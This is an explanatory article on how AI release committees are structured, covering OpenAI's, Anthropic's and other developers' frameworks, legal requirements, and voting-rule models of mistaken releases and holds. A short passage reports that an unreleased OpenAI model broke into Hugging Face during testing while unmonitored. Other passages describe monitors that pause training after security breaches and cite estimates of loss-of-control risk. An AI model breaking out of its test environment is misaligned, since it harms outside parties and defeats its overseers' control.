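# How committee size and structure shape decisions to release AI models

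## What is a release decision, and in what ways can it go wrong?

A release decision is an AI company's choice about whether to let people, either the public or only its own staff, start using a new model. At large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, several people usually contribute: some test what the model can do, others judge the protections around it, and a person or committee with authority makes the final decision. A committee's make-up may affect what it decides. Committees can differ in size, in whether a single member can stop a launch, and in whether the members are safety researchers or executives with a launch date to meet. Public records of these committees are sparse, so much of the evidence about how their make-up affects decisions comes from formal models, experiments on groups, and the records of older approval bodies in other fields.

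### What goes in and what comes out

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for models that could contribute to a catastrophe, staff run automated tests before every covered launch and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The tests check for specific dangerous abilities, such as whether the model could give someone with only basic technical training real help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find tools or techniques that get more out of it.

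If a model does have such an ability, a second document, the Safeguards Report, describes the ways this particular launch could lead to harm, which protections guard against each, how well they work, and how much risk remains. Protections include training the model to refuse harmful requests and limiting access to vetted customers. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of leaders from across the company, reviews both reports. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards too weak and suggest stronger ones or a narrower launch. OpenAI's leadership then decides.

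Test results can change the conditions for releasing a model. OpenAI announced in its September 2026 post *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two danger levels in the company's framework, and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

Calling a release decision "go/no-go" simplifies it slightly, since a company can release a model to everyone, release it to a few customers or with some features switched off, delay it, or cancel it. The simplification matters little because each restricted version is a separate proposal with its own risk. A committee that rejects a general launch and then accepts a limited one has made two release decisions.

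European rules follow the same loop. The European Commission describes its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, companies that sign the code agree to assess a model's risks in full before placing it on the market and to decide whether those risks are acceptable. If they are not, the company adds protections and assesses the model again. Companies write their own criteria for "acceptable", so the hardest part of the decision is still theirs.

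Committee members also have to define serious harm before they can estimate its probability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The definition in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The same model could have a 0.1% chance of causing the first and a 2% chance of causing the second, so an estimate of "about 1%" is of little use to the committee's superiors unless the committee names the event.

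### Two errors, and who pays for them

A company makes a mistaken release when it approves a model it should have held back, and a mistaken hold when it blocks or delays a model that was safe enough to release. Whether a decision was mistaken depends on the facts about the model, including facts nobody knew at the time, so even an excellent committee will make some mistakes of both kinds.

A mistaken release mostly harms people outside the company, such as patients at a hospital whose computers go down in an attack that the model made possible. The company also suffers some harm through lawsuits, lost customers and tighter regulation.

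A mistaken hold first hurts the company, which loses revenue and ground to competitors. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after a security incident, and wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to research. That was a pause in training, and nothing suggests it was a mistake, but needlessly delaying a launch would cause similar losses. People who would have used the model also lose out, mostly without ever knowing it.

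Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that holding back a model can also harm the public. If one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, which works only where a pause would give the lead to a less careful developer. The company concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen", but the possible harm is still a legitimate reason against holding a model back.

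A mistaken release is also easier to detect than a mistaken decision to withhold a model, because harm from a release can be discovered, but no one can observe that a withheld model would have been harmless.

### The release threshold

How sure of a model's safety should a committee be before it says yes? Call the probability that the model would cause serious harm *p*. Let H be the cost of releasing an unsafe model and D the cost of holding back a safe one, and count the correct decisions as costing nothing. Then, on average:

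- releasing costs *p* × H
- holding costs (1 − *p*) × D

Releasing is the better choice when *p*H is less than (1 − *p*)D. Moving the *p* terms to one side gives *p*(D + H) < D, and so:

*p* < D / (D + H)

The right-hand side is the release threshold, the highest probability of serious harm at which releasing is still right. The threshold is 10% if H is 9 times D, 1% if H is 99 times D, and 0.1% if H is 999 times D. Because only the ratio matters, a company has to decide how many needless holds it would accept to avoid one mistaken release (99 at a 1% threshold), but it doesn't have to put a dollar figure on a catastrophe.

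Medicine has long used the same arithmetic to decide when to treat a patient who may be ill. H and D are differences between what happens if you act and what happens if you don't. For example, *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* includes a table that assigns a loss of 95 to missing a disease, 15 to a disease that doctors catch and treat, 5 to an unneeded intervention and 0 to leaving a healthy person alone. A treated patient still has a loss of 15, so the added loss from missing the disease is 95 minus 15, or 80. The threshold for intervening is therefore 5/(5 + 80), about 5.9%.

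This matters for AI because holding a model back may not prevent all of the harm. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, and half of the expected damage will happen regardless, H drops from 99 times D to 49.5 times D and the threshold roughly doubles, to 2%. OpenAI's framework allows this kind of adjustment if the company says publicly that it is making the change, finds that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Without conditions like these, every developer could cite the others as a reason to loosen its own rules in turn.

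D also depends on the alternative to releasing now. A week's delay does far less harm than cancellation, so if a week's work would fix the problem, a committee choosing between "now" and "next week" should be much stricter than one choosing between "now" and "never".

The threshold also depends on whose losses the company counts, and a company can leave out other people's losses without acting in bad faith. If only one-eleventh of the harm would fall on the company and it ignores the rest, H drops from 99 times D to 9 times D and the threshold rises from 1% to 10%.

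Testing more is often better than immediately deciding to release or hold a model. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two probability thresholds for doctors, between which it is best to order a test. Suppose again that H is 99 times D, and that a test flags 80% of unsafe models, wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and causes a delay with a loss of a tenth of D. At a 1% probability of harm, releasing or holding without the test leads to an average loss of 0.99 D. Testing first and following the result reduces the average loss to about 0.40 D, including the delay. With these numbers, the test is worth running when the probability of harm is between about 0.25% and 3.9%. Below that range the committee should release the model without testing, and above it the committee should hold the model without testing, because the result isn't worth the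 delay.

OpenAI's framework contains no such number. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic comes closer to the formula because it promises to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, but it doesn't commit to a percentage either. Outsiders would have to infer a company's threshold from what it releases.

### Three faults that look alike

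When a committee releases too much, people tend to blame bad judgment, which can mean at least three things. Its discrimination may be poor, meaning that it can't tell safe models from unsafe ones at any threshold. Its calibration may be poor, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated committee gives each of 100 models a 5% chance of harm, about five should turn out harmful. Or the committee's discrimination and calibration may both be good, but it applies the wrong threshold.

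Imagine 1,000 models, far more than any real committee will see, of which 14 are unsafe. The best available evidence sorts them into two piles. The first has 800 models, 4 of them unsafe (0.5%), and the second has 200, with 10 unsafe (5%). H is 99 times D, so the right threshold is 1%. Here is how four committees would do:

| Committee | Probabilities it states | Threshold it applies | Mistaken releases | Mistaken holds | Total cost, in units of D |
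|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.5% and 5% | 1% | 4 | 190 | 586 |
| Wrong threshold | 0.5% and 5% | 10% | 14 | 0 | 1,386 |
| Poor calibration | 0.05% and 0.5% | 1% | 14 | 0 | 1,386 |
| Poor discrimination | 1.4% for every model | 1% | 0 | 986 | 986 |

The committee with the wrong threshold is perfectly calibrated, but it still releases all 1,000 models, and the resulting losses are more than twice those from the faultless committee's decisions. Training in forecasting would not help, because the committee already knows that the second pile carries a 5% risk. It considers that risk acceptable, perhaps because it counts only the harm that would fall on the company.

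The poorly calibrated committee has an identical record for a different reason. It ranks the piles correctly and applies the right threshold, but it understates every risk tenfold. Nobody could tell the two committees apart from their launches alone.

Faults can also cancel each other out. If the understating committee had a threshold of 0.1%, which is ten times too strict, it would make exactly the same decisions as the faultless one. Correcting its probabilities without also correcting the threshold would then make it hold everything.

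The committee with poor discrimination is also calibrated, since 14 in 1,000 is 1.4%, but it gives every model that same estimate because it can't tell the riskier models from the safer ones. It looks cautious here only because 1.4% is above the threshold. If 7 of the 1,000 models had been unsafe, it would have stated 0.7% and released them all. Moving the threshold wouldn't solve this, because for any committee, moving it in either direction reduces one kind of error and increases the other. To reduce both at once, a committee needs better discrimination, which requires better evidence or better use of the evidence it has. Even the faultless committee would benefit from better discrimination, since it still releases 4 unsafe models and holds back 190 safe ones.

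### The parts of a committee's structure

A group can apply a threshold that none of its members chose. Five people may all think 1% is the right limit but disagree about whether a given model exceeds it. The outcome then depends on how the company has set up the group's decision-making. Eight features of that setup matter here.

The simplest feature of a committee is its size, the number of people whose judgment counts. Extra members help most when they make different mistakes. Reviewers who read the same report, or who all hold shares in the company, are prone to making the same mistakes, known as correlated errors. The voting rule sets how many members must agree to approve a release or object to block it. A veto lets one person or body stop a release alone, and the holder may be outside the committee. For example, OpenAI gave its board's Safety and Security Committee the authority to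 delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns (OpenAI, 2025).

A committee's role can be binding or advisory. An advisory committee, such as the SAG, makes a recommendation, and someone else decides. An override is when a higher authority goes against a recommendation or a decision made at a lower level. Appointment covers who picks the members, how long they serve and who can remove them. It matters most when the person who picks the members also wants to launch the model.

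The order in which people speak can also affect the decision. If the chief executive opens the meeting by saying the model looks ready, later speakers may agree even when their own evidence suggests otherwise. Deference means following a superior, an expert or earlier speakers in this way.

The default is what happens if nobody decides or the evidence is unclear. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as over a danger threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. A company could instead let a launch go ahead on the planned date unless somebody objects. With these different defaults, two committees with the same members and the same doubts would produce different results.

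Named responsibility, the last of these, is whether a particular person answers for the outcome. Companies that sign the EU code commit to defining clear responsibilities for risk at all levels of the organisation, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Such rules are meant to guard against diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less personally responsible for an outcome they share with others, so that a committee of twelve can approve a model without any member feeling responsible for the decision.

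## Who makes the release decision at the leading AI companies?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks decides whether to release a model. At Anthropic, two people decide together. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon leave the decision to senior executives or internal councils, and mostly don't name the people involved. Boards of directors usually oversee these decisions instead of making them, although OpenAI's board can reverse one.

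These descriptions come from the companies' own documents, which show who has the authority to decide. Someone else may make the actual decision in the days before a launch.

### OpenAI: a panel advises and one person decides

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company. It also covers AI agents that only staff will use, if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. When it is unclear whether a launch falls under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has the final say. The group also approves the company's threat models, which are written accounts of how a dangerous ability could lead to severe harm. These powers shape the evidence before anyone debates a launch, because a danger that appears in no threat model is unlikely to be tested for.

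The SAG sends its advice on the launch to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates. That person decides whether to launch and accepts any remaining risk.

The CEO or delegate doesn't have to wait for the SAG either. OpenAI specifies that leadership can decide without the group's participation, so that "the SAG does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning to block a decision by prolonging debate. Without this clause, the panel could in effect veto a release by repeatedly asking for more tests. The clause also lets leadership skip the SAG altogether, not just cut short a long delay. A CEO could use it to launch a model despite unresolved objections, or to withdraw one before the panel could meet. Urgent cases can also go through a fast track, in which the SAG speeds up its own review and its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership.

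OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year, renewable terms, which OpenAI says keeps experience in the group while bringing in fresh perspectives. But a member who objects to a launch may depend for reappointment on someone who wanted it to go ahead. It is hard to say how much this adds to the existing pressure on members, because they are company leaders who presumably already answer to the CEO in their main jobs.

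The SAG's chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG", and the framework contains no voting rule. OpenAI expects the role of chair to rotate. Suppose the group had nine members, and six thought a model's safeguards were too weak while the chair thought they were fine. The chair could still recommend deployment to the CEO, and that would count as the SAG's view. The six might get their objections into the written reasons, but the framework doesn't entitle them to a separate dissent. This limits the importance of the SAG's size, because a larger group brings in more opinions without making it any harder for the chair to recommend deployment.

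OpenAI also tells the SAG that if it wants further action, it should try to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This is sensible if the alternative is cancelling a launch over a problem that a small fix would solve, but it could also encourage a doubtful panel to recommend a smaller remedy than the evidence supports.

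If the evidence is unclear, OpenAI's default on paper is to hold the release. A model with a High-level dangerous capability can't launch until its safeguards are strong enough. But leadership has the final say on whether the risk is low enough, so one person can end the hold. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI must still document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer be valid.

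OpenAI has a stricter default for some of its work during training. In August 2026 it described a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If those teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Uncertainty therefore leads to a stop without a decision from the CEO, but pausing a training run for an afternoon is also far less disruptive than calling off a launch.

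The SAG depends on other employees for its evidence, and the state of the teams that supply it was disputed in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained. Later in the year, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote a letter to the SAG and the board's safety committee, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They argued that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Such fear could keep concerns from reaching the SAG, but the three are parties to the dispute, and their letter doesn't allege that anyone withheld evidence about a launch.

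### Is the 2025 framework still in force?

These rules come from the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, which appears to be the latest that OpenAI has published. In May 2026 OpenAI wrote that the document "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August, after a security incident and early signs that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the company said it would "evolve" the framework. Constantin (2026) called this a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* and noted that most of the document dates from December 2023.

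In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. When OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached that level, the announcement still linked to the 2025 framework.

The revision could change when people make go/no-go decisions as well as who makes them. In the security incident, an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin reported, citing OpenAI's chief scientist, that the company wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A committee that meets before a launch would have met too late to prevent the incident. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said it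 was working on a framework to codify such practices. (Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, is the stage at which models learn to act as agents.) OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, likewise sorts safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. If these plans become binding, someone will have to approve a model several times before the SAG considers its launch, and OpenAI will have to decide whether the SAG, the research managers or somebody else gives those approvals.

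### What OpenAI's board can stop

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its role under the Preparedness Framework is fairly limited. The SSC can see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports, and the full board may then reverse a decision or order a different course.

The SSC gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for certain conditions. According to the Delaware attorney general's statement, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the committee can "oversee and review" OpenAI's technology development and stop the release of a new product. It can also require extra protections and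 halt a model that OpenAI's ordinary rules would have allowed.

The SSC had four members in November 2025, when Fortune (2025) published an interview with its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter said the committee's concerns covered the whole range of safety and security issues that widely used AI systems raise, not just existential ones. The article's examples ranged from help with weapons of mass destruction to a chatbot so badly designed that it harms users' mental health. This remit is wider than the SAG's under the Preparedness Framework, which tracks only biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement risks. The SSC could therefore block a launch over a harm that the SAG had no duty to assess.

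In September 2026 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee, which would bring it to five members if nobody has left. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk over the next year, and 15% over the next three years, that rapidly advancing AI leads to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. It is unusual for someone with a say in release decisions to give such estimates. He described the numbers as subjective and unstable, and they concern AI development as a whole, so they don't establish a threshold for releasing a model, but they suggest how he may approach the evidence. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

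The attorneys general require directors of OpenAI's for-profit company to consider "only the Mission" on safety and security issues (agreement with the California Attorney General, 2025). That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The same rule applies to decisions by SSC members, and neither group may weigh the financial interests of stockholders.

In the previous section's formula, this removes investors' lost profits from D, the harm from holding back a safe model. D still includes the losses of people who would have benefited from the model, but it is smaller, so the release threshold should be stricter than a purely commercial board's. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, considers this rule the most important of the 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained. Its weakness is that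 it applies to directors, while an executive makes the first decision on a launch. A CEO who gives weight to revenue could approve a model that the directors would have held under the rule, and the rule would then matter only if they reviewed the decision and intervened.

They may also be reluctant to step in against colleagues. When the restructuring took effect, the nonprofit and the for-profit company had the same directors except for Kolter, who sat only on the nonprofit's board. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, the former OpenAI employee Page Hedley argued that this overlap seriously weakened the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the company's directors, since they would mostly be firing themselves. Another condition in the Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) partly addresses this by requiring that, within a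 year, at least two nonprofit directors, including the SSC's chair, not sit on the company's board. Christiano's statement mentions only the nonprofit board, so he may be the second such director. The attorney general also gets advance notice of significant changes in how the company is governed.

Under the Preparedness Framework, the CEO's decision stands unless the board acts. To use its veto, the SSC therefore has to learn of a problem, meet and object, ideally before the launch date. Not For Private Gain's earlier *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) described the nonprofit as having "approval rights" over safety and security decisions, which could wrongly suggest that each launch needs the nonprofit's approval. If the committee objects after a launch, OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't take back one whose weights (the files needed to run it)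 people have already downloaded.

### Anthropic: two people decide

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, gives the decision jointly to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside management that elects some of the company's directors.

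Two people therefore have to approve a release, compared with one at OpenAI. How much protection the second person adds depends on what happens when they disagree, and a rule that two people decide together doesn't by itself specify that. If disagreement means that the model stays unreleased, each of them has a veto. If the CEO's view prevails, the RSO is in effect an adviser, much like the chair of OpenAI's SAG. Even a formal veto protects less if the CEO can replace the person who holds it.

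The board and the LTBT normally hear about a release decision only after it is made, so they have limited influence over any single launch. They can still affect later launches. If the LTBT repeatedly disliked the decisions it read about, it could choose different directors, who could choose a different CEO, though this would take far longer than a launch does.

Anthropic makes an exception for decisions that rely heavily on risk relative to other developers, which both the board and the LTBT must approve. These decisions use the argument from the previous section that holding a model back prevents less harm if a rival's is just as dangerous. The argument can be correct, but a company under commercial pressure will also find it easy to believe.

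OpenAI handles the same temptation with the conditions described earlier and doesn't add another approver. Anthropic's exception brings in people further from the launch. But someone still has to judge whether a case rests "heavily" on comparisons with rivals. If the CEO and RSO make that judgment themselves, they also control whether the board and the LTBT get a say.

### The other large developers

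The other companies have published less about who decides. They also revise their policies often, so the dates below matter.

Google DeepMind uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptably low. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of the company's danger thresholds can go on general release only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" finds the safety case adequate. The document gives three examples of bodies that could review the company's response to a dangerous capability, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council, but doesn't specify which would handle a given launch. The arrangement is more formal than OpenAI's in one respect, because the body must approve the release rather than just advise on it. But outsiders don't know who sits on the body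 or how it votes, so they can't tell whether it is independent of the people who want to launch.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. They receive the test results and a recommendation, which must include an argument that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Under Amazon's framework from the same month, reports of dangerous capabilities go to the senior vice-president of the team that built the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The senior vice-president's team has the most to gain from a launch, while the other two have different responsibilities. Senior leadership then reviews the safeguards and decides whether to release the model.

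Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, senior decision-makers decide whether to release a model, drawing on assessments from researchers inside and outside the company. Meta does not release a model it rates as high-risk until protections reduce the risk. The August 2025 framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks but is less clear about who makes the final decision to launch.

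The table sets these arrangements side by side. "Not stated" refers to the framework of the date given above.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who else can block | Who appoints | Published size | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SAG | CEO or delegate | SSC and full board | Leadership appoints the SAG and its chair | None for the SAG; SSC had 4 members in November 2025 | Hold a highly capable model until leadership judges the risk low enough |
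| Anthropic | Staff, through risk reports | CEO and RSO together | Board and LTBT, if the case rests heavily on rivals' risk | LTBT elects some directors | 2 | No board vote, except in cases resting heavily on rivals' risk |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | A corporate governance body | Not stated | Not stated | None | Hold until the body accepts the safety case |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or delegates | Not stated | Not stated | None | Hold until they approve |
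| Amazon | Staff who test the model | Senior leadership | Not stated | Not stated | None | Hold until leadership approves the safeguards |
| Meta | Internal and external researchers | Senior decision-makers | Not stated | Not stated | None | Hold a high-risk model until protections reduce the risk |
| xAI | Risk owners, for their own risks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None | Not stated |

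Most of these companies would by default hold a dangerous model until someone approves it. Senior management usually has the power to lift the hold, and most of the frameworks don't clearly give anyone outside management the power to keep it in place.

G42, an AI developer based in Abu Dhabi, published a framework in February 2025 that sets up a four-member Frontier AI Governance Board, made up of its chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel. None of the four has a title that involves selling or building the product. Two of them work on responsible AI and may well see a given model in the same way.

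*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Governance was one of the four areas it covered, along with how companies identify, analyse and treat risks. The scores are based on what each framework commits the company to do, so they are useful for spotting gaps such as a missing decision-maker. But a company could score well for a committee that never meets, or poorly because its document is vague, even if it is careful in practice.

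### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices for carrying out its safety processes, and how the company reviews its risk assessments and protections when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law lets developers choose the decision-making structure. A company could give the decision to one executive or to a committee of twenty, as long as it describes its practices and follows them.

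OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that counts legally in California. That framework has only a short section on responsibility. For details of who decides on deployment, it refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework, which contains the filibuster clause and the board's power to reverse decisions. It is unclear whether a court would treat that appendix as part of what OpenAI has legally promised to follow.

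The EU's Code of Practice goes into more detail for companies that sign it. It divides responsibility for serious risks into four parts: overseeing the company's risk processes, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that management, and providing assurance that it works. A board committee can handle oversight, for example, and an internal auditor can handle assurance. The executive in charge of support and monitoring should not also run the research or product development that creates the risk. Of all these rules, that one comes closest to regulating who sits on a release committee, because it puts at least one senior person in the process whose main job isn't to ship the model, though it doesn't give that person a veto.

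OpenAI has assigned oversight for EU purposes to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in Europe. The Frontier Governance Framework describes their role only as "systemic risk oversight" and does not specify whether they could stop a launch that the CEO had approved. Material changes to the framework go to both the Irish directors and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

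In July 2025 Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security.

### What outsiders can't see

OpenAI doesn't publish the names or number of people on its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so the group could be mostly safety researchers or mostly product managers. The Preparedness Framework says who chooses the members, which may matter more, but not how many of them would lose money or standing if a launch were delayed.

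OpenAI keeps internal records of the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and any employee can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. For major launches, the company also promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluation results and its reasons for deploying, although it may shorten or redact them to protect safety or intellectual property.

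That list omits votes, dissents and the SAG's recommendation itself. If the SAG advised against a launch and the CEO went ahead, OpenAI could publish the CEO's reasons without mentioning the advice. It could also leave out that the chair had sided with a minority of the group. Outsiders therefore can't count how often leadership has overridden the SAG, or even confirm that it has ever happened. A long run of launches without a public override might mean that leadership always follows the group's advice, or that the group has learned which advice leadership will accept.

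Anthropic's arrangement makes it easier to tell who approved a launch, because two office-holders decide jointly. A decision not to launch is less visible. If the RSO talked the CEO out of a release in a private meeting, the board might never hear about it, even though such a case would be the most useful evidence that requiring the RSO's approval matters.

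## How does the number of people who can say no change the errors?

When more people can each veto a release, a company releases fewer unsafe models but also blocks more safe ones. The reverse happens when more people can each approve a release alone. The effect of adding a reviewer therefore depends on which of these powers the reviewer gets.

### Series and parallel approval

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1986) addressed this question while comparing centralised economies with markets. They assumed that every reviewer sometimes rejects good projects and accepts bad ones, and compared two ways of arranging reviewers. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from one reviewer and then from another. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can approve it, so a project that one rejects gets a second chance with the other.

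If each reviewer independently approves a project with probability *p*, then it goes ahead with probability:

- *p*² in series
- 1 − (1 − *p*)², or 2*p* − *p*², in parallel

Both good and bad projects are more likely to be approved when one reviewer's approval is enough (parallel) than when every reviewer must approve (series). For example, suppose two reviewers each independently approve 80% of safe AI models and 30% of unsafe ones. In series, they release 64% of the safe models and 9% of the unsafe ones. In parallel, they release 96% of the safe models and 51% of the unsafe ones.

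The two formulas differ by 2*p*(1 − *p*), the probability that the reviewers disagree. In the working-paper version of the article, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) used this to simplify the choice. The arrangement makes no difference when both reviewers agree, so a company only has to ask whether it wants to release the models that get mixed reviews.

Anthropic's joint decision by its CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer is a series arrangement if a no from either of them stops the launch.

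These formulas treat each reviewer's standards as fixed, but people may adjust their standards to their position, a case the working paper also covers. A reviewer in a parallel system knows that nobody will recheck an approval and that other reviewers have already rejected some of the incoming projects, so it makes sense to be stricter. In series, another check catches some of the mistakes, so each reviewer can be more lenient. Once reviewers adjust like this, the parallel system is no longer certain to accept more good projects. A company that adds a layer of approval may therefore get less protection than it expects, because people at the existing layers relax.

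### Five reviewers and five possible rules

Most committees require more than one member's approval but not everyone's. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) models a committee in which all the members review each project at the same time and some minimum number must approve it.

Suppose five reviewers each object to an unsafe model with probability 0.7 and to a safe one with probability 0.2. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, although real reviewers share evidence and make correlated errors. If one objection blocks a release, an unsafe model gets through only when all five reviewers miss the problem, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. A safe model gets through only when nobody objects, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the panel blocks about 67% of safe models.

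The table gives the results for each possible rule. As before, H is the loss from releasing an unsafe model and D is the loss from holding back a safe one. The last two columns show the average loss per model if 10% of models are unsafe and D is 1.

| Objections needed to block | Unsafe models released | Safe models held | Cost if H = 20 | Cost if H = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 67% | 0.61 | **0.65** |
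| 2 | 3.1% | 26% | **0.30** | 0.85 |
| 3 | 16% | 5.8% | 0.38 | 3.31 |
| 4 | 47% | 0.7% | 0.95 | 9.44 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.03% | 1.66 | 16.64 |

Requiring two objections to hold a model works best at H = 20, and requiring only one works best at H = 200. Holding every model would give a loss of 0.90, so at H = 200 a simple majority vote (three objections) is far worse than never releasing anything.

The best voting rule changes with H because each number of objections corresponds to a different probability that the model is unsafe. That probability is 0.76% when exactly one of the five reviewers objects and 6.7% when exactly two do. At H = 20, the release threshold, D/(D + H), is 4.8%, so the panel should release a model that draws one objection and hold one that draws two. At H = 200, the threshold is 0.5%, so the panel should hold a model that draws even one objection. A company that chooses a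 voting rule therefore also implicitly chooses a release threshold. With these reviewers, requiring two objections to hold a model only makes sense if H is between about 14 and 130 times D.

The best rule also depends on what share of the models under review are unsafe. Sah and Stiglitz proved that a committee should require more approvals when the projects it reviews are worse. If only 1% of models were unsafe instead of 10%, the best rule would be three objections at H = 20 and two at H = 200. So if a company's models are becoming more dangerous, it should require fewer objections to block a launch, even if its reviewers are as good as before.

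In the 1988 model, simple majority voting is the best rule if reviewers are equally prone to both kinds of error and an unscreened project would break even on average. AI releases are unlikely to meet the second condition if a mistaken release is many times worse than a mistaken hold.

The panel's size and voting rule need to change together. If the company doubles the panel to ten but still lets any one member block a release, the panel holds 89% of safe models, up from 67%. At H = 200, the average loss rises from 0.65 to 0.80, because the smaller panel already prevented almost all mistaken releases. If the company instead requires three or four objections from the ten to block a release, the average loss falls to 0.32, because the company uses the additional evidence. This matches another of Sah and Stiglitz's results, that as a committee grows, the number of approvals it requires should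 rise, but by less than the number of members added.

Reviewing in sequence saves work but takes longer. If the five reviewers look at a model one after another and stop at the first objection, an unsafe model needs an average of 1.4 reviews and a safe one 3.4, compared with five each when everyone reviews at once. But a model that passes has to wait for all five reviews. If each takes a week, the model launches four weeks later than it would with simultaneous review. Sah and Stiglitz noted that such delays can reduce a project's value if competitors act in the meantime.

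### When members vote strategically

All of this assumes that reviewers object whenever their own evidence looks bad. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that a rational juror who wants the right verdict may not vote according to their own evidence, and that requiring unanimity to convict can then make convicting an innocent defendant more likely.

When conviction requires a unanimous vote, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if every other juror votes to convict. A juror who privately leans towards innocence can therefore reason that, if their vote matters, the other eleven have seen evidence of guilt and their own view is probably wrong, and so vote to convict.

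The same reasoning applies to a panel where a single objection blocks release. A reviewer who sees a warning sign knows that objecting will change the outcome only if the other four approve. In that case, only one of the five reviewers objects, and the probability of harm is 0.76%. At H = 20, this is well below the 4.8% threshold, so the reviewer should approve the model despite the warning sign.

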